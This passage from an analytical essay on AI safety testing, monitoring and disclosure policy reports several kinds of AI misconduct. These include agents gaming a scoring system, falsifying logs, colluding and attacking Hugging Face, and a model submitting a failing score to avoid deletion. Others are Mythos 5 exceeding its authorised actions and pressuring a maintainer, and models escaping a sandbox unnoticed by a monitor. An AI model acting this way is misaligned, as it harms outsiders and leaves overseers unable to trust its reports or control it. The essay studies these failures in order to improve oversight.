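|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Showed awareness of a test | 1–2% |
| Experimental models, 2025 | Showed awareness of a test | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified a test | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned that it might be in a test | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Considered whether it was in a test | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% |

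The last figure is the most useful, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. It comes from Anthropic's audit, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity and a second model scores the findings. Earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often awareness mattered but giving almost no estimate of its effect. The affected choice might be trivial, or it might be whether to report a security hole or use it.

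Experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can seriously distort the results. Researchers can suppress or strengthen that awareness and compare how the model behaves. Hobbhahn reports that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, so a model that recognises a test would look safer than it is.

Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that either Anthropic or UK AISI had tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of Anthropic's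 scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. That is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### What a clean result proves

A safety test's usefulness depends heavily on whether models recognise that they are being tested, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that ten out of 100 models would do something dangerous in real use, and that the other 90 always pass the test.

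Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. If the test catches nine of them, 91 models pass and one of those is dangerous, so a pass cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. But suppose the dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, and it catches only one. Then 99 models pass, nine of them dangerous. The chance of danger after a pass is about 9%, so the company learns almost nothing from a test that costs the same as before.

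A failure is as informative in the second case as in the first, because the harmless models still never fail. This is a good reason to keep testing even if passes become worthless. It also means officials shouldn't give passes and failures equal weight.

Events in UK AISI's own laboratory suggest that a model won't necessarily behave well in real use just because it suspects a test there too. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar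 things, though less prominently.

So believing that nothing is real can make a model either more or less dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any alarming result by pointing out that the model thought it was a test.

Tests of ability avoid part of the problem. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether a model can work out its circumstances and get round oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't deceive its makers, whatever its goals, and the paper makes this argument for the Gemini models of its time. But the argument works only while models fail, and a model can fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and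 then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

The usual backup is to monitor models while they work, generally by having another AI read their actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's December figures, found that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than expected. Without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models had been about six minutes.

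The institute also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested lacked the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. But the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

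### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well they can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

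Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked for every task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators found falsified records in 7% of the transcripts they examined.

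OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder wrote at the time. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. That is partly reassuring, since the agents showed little interest in anything beyond a good mark, but it is also worrying because companies routinely train and test agents on scored tasks, any of which could give an agent the same motive.

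The test itself made cheating more likely. The investigators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be beaten in the intended way, so an agent that played fair on one of those would certainly fail. In a smaller case with a similar cause, UK AISI says it accidentally set up an unsolvable cybersecurity test, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on a service outside the institute's systems. That attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

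The investigation had serious limits. It covered mainly 7–13 July, although the trouble began earlier and continued afterwards. OpenAI later said that on 19 July five agents had reached its research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. The investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model that sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably. At list prices, the computing for the analysis would have cost about $400,000.

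OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, but some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and a law that applies only once a product is on sale would not cover accidents like this one.

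Lawsuits are useful because they make companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders, but they could also discourage companies from looking for their own accidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had got into real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had missed some transcripts, found a fourth case among them and widened the search to roughly 481 million. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Regulators could counter this incentive by punishing companies much more heavily for incidents they conceal than for incidents they report.

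### Whose fault the accidents were

In Anthropic's four cases, an outside partner had built the tests. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from the letter. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to the company's security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

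The second explanation fits the evidence better. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it then did for all its cybersecurity tests, so a faulty connection can't explain what happened there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, but still calls the incident serious.

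If the fault lies partly in the models, the tests also did some good by exposing it before customers gave those models similar work. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success. This is one of the clearest cases of testing changing what a developer did, although nobody had planned to get the result through incidents.

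However, the incident weakens the case for calling tests no-regret. The test harmed the people at Hugging Face, who had no say in it. That harm would have been the same if superintelligence posed no risk, so someone who expects little danger from AI should want fewer dangerous tests, or much safer ones.

### Whether tests help developers build stronger models

A test can also speed up the progress it is meant to monitor. Developers learn from the results where a model is weak, and an automatically scored hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack.

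Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. The nearest evidence is what companies withhold from publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". But most of that evidence is probably about how Anthropic works, and a regulator can test a model without publishing such information. Companies also already have many coding and mathematics tests that they built to improve their products, so a few more for hacking or biology are unlikely to change the pace of AI development much.

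The evidence that tests become targets is stronger. Hobbhahn describes models that search for the grading program and reason about what the grader will reward. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. A meter on the farmer's pump can become a target in the same way.

Testers can check for it by keeping some tests secret. If a model behaves well in 95% of cases on tests its developer has seen and 70% on similar secret tests, the higher figure mostly reflects practice. Secret tests become less useful each time a developer sees them, so someone has to keep paying for new ones.

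### Containment and assessors inside the companies

Better containment should prevent many accidents like those of 2026. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and has worked on its sandboxes and monitoring. The institute believes a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, as engineers would expect of a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus.

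Companies may also overlook vulnerabilities in their own systems. METR's staff tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents, spending three weeks on each company, and found new vulnerabilities in both. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

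In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. Each agreed its scope with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

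This improves on the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked from one document under terms that allowed Anthropic to suppress everything they wrote. An assessor with daily access can see how a model was trained, watch a test while it runs and notice what a risk report leaves out. Apollo Research (2026) argues that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of tests, so assessors will need to see more than a finished model's answers.

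The comparison with bank examiners is generous, however, because a bank can't send its examiners away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, because METR has too few people and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

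Gyges wrote before the terms came out, and their ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint. But the public still has to take much of the first results on trust. METR published its main conclusions about AI research at Anthropic and listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't show most of its best evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that nobody can develop standards while the evidence stays private. Auditors normally check accounts against rules that everyone knows, but AI assessors are still working out what the rules should be, using evidence that most other researchers can't see.

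Assessors also add a small risk, because they hold secrets worth stealing. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What better design can fix

Many of the failures of 2026 came from the way particular people set up particular tests. Others would remain however careful the testers were.

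| Problem | Where it comes from | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached real companies and people | Design of the test | Stronger isolation, and monitors that can stop a run |
| Impossible tasks encouraged cheating | Design of the test | Checking that every task has a legitimate solution |
| Companies could veto or redact findings | Terms of access | A legal right to inspect and publish |
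| A pass led to wider use than the evidence justified | Decisions after the test | Saying in advance what a pass permits and when it expires |
| Models recognised the test | Testing itself, increasingly | More realistic tests, tools that read a model's internal activity, checks during real use |
| A clean result said little about the next model | Testing itself | Testing again, and stopping if the tests have saturated |

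Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. The safest place to test a hacking agent is a network isolated from all real systems, but a capable model is also most likely to recognise that kind of network as a test. UK AISI used to allow internet access during its tests, which made them more realistic but put outsiders at risk. Testers can reduce this conflict by building better imitations of the internet or by replaying records of real work. Some of it will remain, because no responsible tester would give a model a real chance to cause a disaster just to see what it would do.

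Tests of ability are easier to defend than tests of good behaviour. Testers can check whether a model can find flaws in software by giving it copies of the software on a sealed machine, and a high score is useful even if the model detects that it is being tested. Hospitals and software companies can then prepare for attackers with the same ability, whether or not the model itself is trustworthy. But testers have to infer whether a model would leave a real network alone, based on settings where it has nothing to gain by interfering or detects signs that it is being watched.

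## What companies and governments do with the information disclosed

A safety report has no effect unless it changes a reader's decisions. Some critics of disclosure rules fear that nobody will act on the reports, and others fear that officials will use the information to interfere too much. In 2026 AI companies published long accounts of their safety work, but it was hard to tell what most of these accounts had changed. Meanwhile the American government, which had dropped compulsory reporting, forced two leading models off the market for 18 days.

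### What a report is worth

Suppose an official has to decide whether to restrict a new AI model. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case leaving it on the market will do 100 units of harm. Restricting it prevents that harm but does 20 units of harm itself, because people lose the use of the model. With no further information, the official should not restrict it, since the expected harm from leaving it on the market is only 10 units.

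A report on the model is worth the amount by which it lowers that expected cost:

*value of information = expected cost of deciding without it − expected cost of deciding with it*

If the report were always right, the official would restrict the model only when it was dangerous. The expected cost would be 10% of 20, or 2, so the report would be worth 8. A more realistic report flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An official who restricted every flagged model would do so 16% of the time, at an expected cost of 3.2, and would leave a dangerous model on the market 3% of the time, at an expected cost of 3. The total is 6.2, so this report is worth 3.8.

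| Report | What the official does | Expected cost | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the model alone | 10 | – |
| Always right | Acts on it | 2 | 8 |
| Fairly accurate | Acts on alarms | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Fairly accurate | Ignores it | 10 | 0 |
| Raises an alarm about half of safe models | Acts on alarms | 13.4 | −3.4 |

These figures leave out the cost of writing and reading the report, so a report that nobody uses is still a small loss. The bottom row shows a larger loss. When half of all safe models set off an alarm, an alarm raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 13%, which is too low to justify intervening. An official who intervenes anyway does more damage than one who never reads the report.

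Even the fairly accurate report can change the official's decision only if the official already put the chance of danger between about 3% and 43%. Below that range, an alarm doesn't justify the restriction, and above it, a clean report doesn't justify leaving the model alone. This weakens the claim that disclosure is worth having on every view of AI risk.

Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous may still want the report, because it could persuade officials who aren't. Cheaper responses can also win support from sceptics. If a repair costing 2 units worked as well as the restriction, an alarm would justify it for anyone who put the probability of danger above about 0.3%.

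### What companies have to disclose

The Californian and New York laws, which use training compute to determine whom they cover, rely mostly on publication. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, relies more on confidential documents.

| Rule | What companies write | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A public framework for managing catastrophic risks and a public report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use go to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
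| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Winter and Bullock think this division of labour is sensible. Publication lets academics and campaigners do some of the checking, while a regulator can see material that would help a competitor or a hacker if it were published. They say state governments generally lack the means to handle sensitive reports securely, and would therefore leave detailed reporting to the federal government, which currently requires none.

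SB 53 lets companies leave trade secrets and anything that would endanger security out of what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The description shows readers where the gaps are, but it doesn't help them judge whether the missing material would have changed their minds.

### Who has acted on it

Other developers are among the most attentive readers. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study their rivals' papers and risk reports to see how they handle alignment training and monitoring. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from each other mainly through publications. But the documents are seldom detailed enough for a rival to copy what works.

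Regulators have reacted more to accidents than to routine paperwork. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic both followed the break-ins by AI agents. The companies had disclosed those incidents, but Hugging Face knew somebody had attacked it, so that incident would probably have become public without any disclosure law. The two companies slowed part of their training after the incidents, but they didn't need a published document to learn what their own models had done.

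Customers who chose a different model because of a published safety framework are harder to find. Buyers can compare price and performance in an afternoon, but they can't easily compare companies' plans for managing disasters that haven't happened. Some large buyers may well ask about safety in private, which the public record would not show.

### Claims too vague to check

Much of what companies publish gives a regulator little to act on. Cotra argued in September 2026 that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra considers the discussion of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety premature because auditors need a definite statement to check.

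Two invented statements show the difference. Almost any company could truthfully say, "We monitor our models closely and consider the risk low." The statement "A monitor reads every action our agents take on internal systems, and caught 46 of 50 planted attacks in June" is specific enough to be proved false, and a regulator could ask about the four attacks the monitor missed.

SB 53 may make developers' frameworks even vaguer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives the promises some force but also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A regulator could correct this by specifying which figures every framework must contain, though Cotra would say that nobody yet knows which figures those should be.

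Cotra proposes producing much more evidence before trying to verify anything. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about a company's models, look for ways to test those hypotheses, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Scientists who don't profit from AI could then help set standards, and readers could tell a tough investigator from a friendly one. The proposal would suit Cotra's employer, METR, which conducts such investigations, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

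Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes the limits METR worked under when it gathered information from companies for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR's questions had to have an obvious connection to risk, so it couldn't simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all of the material. When they could finally talk to others, they found considerations they had missed.

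The process produced some definite answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use designs that let a model reason in a private code instead of English. A regulator could use these statements, since a company that later adopted such a design would have to withdraw its statement or be caught in a lie.

Cotra admits that full research transparency would make companies give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States lose much of its lead over China. Those are large losses for anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous, so full transparency is far from a no-regret policy. Publishing the number of planted attacks a monitor caught sacrifices far less.

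### Reports of incidents

Incident reports avoid some of the vagueness because they describe something that has happened. They should also raise fewer false alarms than predictions do, which makes them more valuable in the calculation above.

The usefulness of incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

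The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but the agents falsified records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report it under that clause. A lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite. If the law is unclear about the best-known AI accident of the year, it will probably miss many smaller ones, including the near misses that Hanson's liability formula was meant to catch.

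California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. These summaries could show whether incidents are becoming more common, if companies report them consistently. They will not show whether officials acted on the reports unless the state chooses to include that information.

### Employees who know more than the reports

An employee can tell officials what a company left out. California law already gives most employees of the leading AI companies some protection, because it forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting a breach of any state, federal or local law. SB 53 extends this protection to warnings about catastrophic risk, but Winter and Bullock point out that the extension covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks.

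Suppose an engineer who works on making a model faster notices it copying itself to an outside server. The general protection applies if the company has broken a law. Otherwise, the engineer may have no protection, because catastrophic risk isn't part of their job. This matters more in AI than in most industries because there are few laws to break. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos without warning anyone.

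A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who warn a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026, but generally doesn't protect people who report a danger that breaks no EU law.

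These protections place little burden on companies. Disgruntled former employees will bring some weak lawsuits, and the agency that takes the reports must be able to keep trade secrets confidential. Unlike routine reporting, whistleblowing gives officials nothing to read until an employee thinks a concern is worth risking a career over, which tends to keep false alarms down. The protections would still be useful if AI were an ordinary technology, since employees could use them to report ordinary dangers.

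### The American interventions of 2026

Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that made AI companies share their safety test results. He counted that requirement among Biden's most "radical practices", as Loesel recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

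On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive work. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

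Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

#### Whether the danger was real

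Anthropic disputed the need for the suspension. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. It later tested eight other models, including weaker ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the response was far out of proportion.

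The government's case is harder to assess because it published so little. An official told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar that other models did not reach. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials who had a few hours to decide might reasonably have worried that a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. But that worry supports a short pause and a quick test, which would not have required barring every foreigner for 18 days.

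The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Miami Herald.

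#### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After the company showed the government the model and its plans, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

Commentators with different politics drew the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the June order as a preapproval system that only claimed to be voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so his two pieces count as one opinion. Still, "licensing"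 seems a fair word for an arrangement in which companies wait for officials to clear a model and have seen what may happen if they don't wait.

Unlike a normal licence, the voluntary scheme has no published conditions. The White House finished the scheme's framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

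On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

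Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the hacking skills that worry officials could help an attacker, but that doesn't explain withholding every page. Companies can't prepare for conditions they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same conditions to the president's friends and critics. Unequal treatment is a plausible concern, since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

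### Whether new knowledge or old powers made this possible

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is poor evidence that reporting duties lead to heavy intervention. No federal reporting duty was in force, and the information that prompted the order came from other companies. The government had helped test the safeguards before release but, according to Anthropic's source, did not object to the launch.

The legal power was also older. Commerce told one company in a confidential letter that it needed a licence for a particular export. Just Security says the letter was probably based on a 2018 export-control law, and that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) adds that Nvidia had received them as recently as the year before.

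It is uncertain whether that law covers the use of an AI model. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

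Commerce could reply that foreigners might copy the model's abilities by distillation, but the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible. A court might eventually have ruled for Anthropic, but a lawsuit takes months and the company lost its product within hours.

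The case of GPT-5.6 fits the sceptics' fear better. OpenAI showed its plans to officials, who used the preview to request changes they couldn't otherwise have sought before the release. The request had force because of what had just happened to Anthropic, and that again depended on older powers. Without the preview, officials could have waited for the release and then ordered a withdrawal, which would have disrupted many more people. Even so, a company that considers its model safe might decide to show the government as little as possible.

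Intervention also led to more information-gathering. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, staff to help with tests, and computing power for government research. A researcher who looked only at the totals could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

### Whether informed governments intervene more lightly

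Winter and Bullock claim that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed its response to an emergency will have to be. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly says that the United States resorts to blunt tools because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies.

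Events in the summer of 2026 partly support them. The administration had dismantled compulsory reporting and later used one of its bluntest tools. After its experts and Anthropic's examined the problem together, they settled on a targeted fix. The request made to OpenAI before release was milder than the order given to Anthropic after release.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so the government already employed people who could have judged Amazon's report. Either nobody asked them in time or their answer didn't settle the matter. The government lacked a rule for how to respond to a finding.

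Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting one part of such a rule, a scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The rating would depend on how much a method adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion. The companies would benefit from a scale that makes their own failures look minor, so the government should have a say in the scoring.

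Disclosure could lead governments to intervene more often, as critics fear, but also more lightly, as advocates hope. In a hypothetical example, a poorly informed government withdraws one model a year for 18 days, while a well-informed one pauses four models for three days each. The informed government intervenes four times as often, but users lose 12 days of access instead of 18. With eight pauses a year, they would lose 24. Assessing the disruption therefore requires both the number of interventions, which critics tend to count, and the severity of each, which advocates tend to emphasize.

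Two cases a few weeks apart, under one unusual administration, can't settle this. A study of many alarms, including those that officials ignored, would provide better evidence.

| What to record | If capacity invites intervention | If knowledge makes intervention lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions as the testing office grows | Rises even when models are no more dangerous | Rises only when models become more dangerous |
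| Scope and length of each one | Broad even when officials had tested the model | Narrower and shorter when officials had tested the model |
| Alarms that led to no action | Few | Many, with a reason on file |
| Interventions that officials later reversed | As common as before | Rarer than before |

A useful comparison would be between governments with similar legal powers but different amounts of information about the same model. An inspector or a congressional committee could also collect the American evidence without publishing anything that would help a hacker. Either would need to see the framework, the requests made to companies and the advice CAISI gave before 12 June.

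## Measures that pay even if the risk from AI is small

Under the strict definition, a measure has to repay its full cost even if there is no AI catastrophe for it to prevent. Reducing ordinary crime (including crime committed with AI's help), epidemics and software faults still counts as a benefit. Repairing widely used software passes this test most easily, provided somebody funds the repairs as well as the search for faults. Replacing obsolete encryption keys passes too, but moving whole governments to new kinds of encryption costs far more. Monitoring for new diseases should pay for itself, while screening DNA orders and hiring technical experts are harder to value.

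People who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe can still want such defences. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in September 2026 that testing AI models was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries had to harden their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He thinks it takes some severe leaps of logic to get from today's risks to human extinction, and he worries mainly about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions.

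### Repairing widely used software

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which had nothing to do with AI, spread through computers that lacked a fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. English hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the Department of Health put the cost at £92 million. The health service could have spent tens of millions of pounds on updates and still saved money by preventing that one attack.

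The people who benefit from repairs often don't pay for them. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language, so a small group of maintainers looks after software that banks, newspapers and shops depend on. In October 2026 the maintainers had to fix two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. Security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

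Word leaked before the fixes were ready. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collects reports from the security companies that watched what followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers recorded an attempted attack while the flaws were still secret |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon began to see demonstration attacks, then attempts that seemed to come from several groups |
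| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP's maintainers released the fixes |
| 24 October | A researcher's decoy server recorded a successful attack |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream found traces of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers |

The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that "mass activity" began shortly after the fixes came out, but most of it seems to have been attempts. SC Media UK wrote on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against decoys and that nobody had reported mass exploitation. The 25 servers came to light later. The harm was real, since some of them belonged to an organisation linked to the US government, but 25 is a tiny number compared with the number of websites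 at risk.

Fast repairs probably deserve only part of the credit. According to one explanation Tsai quotes, the attack worked well on test machines but much less reliably on busy servers. Attackers may find the next flaw easier to exploit.

#### Whether the search was worth it

Looking for the flaws was a bet that criminals would otherwise have found them. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding them led to $500 million of emergency repairs worldwide and $50 million of damage from attacks on servers that hadn't yet been updated. If criminals had found the flaws first, they would have done $5 billion of damage, and the repairs would still have cost $500 million. If nobody had ever found them, there would have been no cost.

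*break-even chance = cost after a search ÷ cost if criminals find the flaws first = 550 ÷ 5,500 = 10%*

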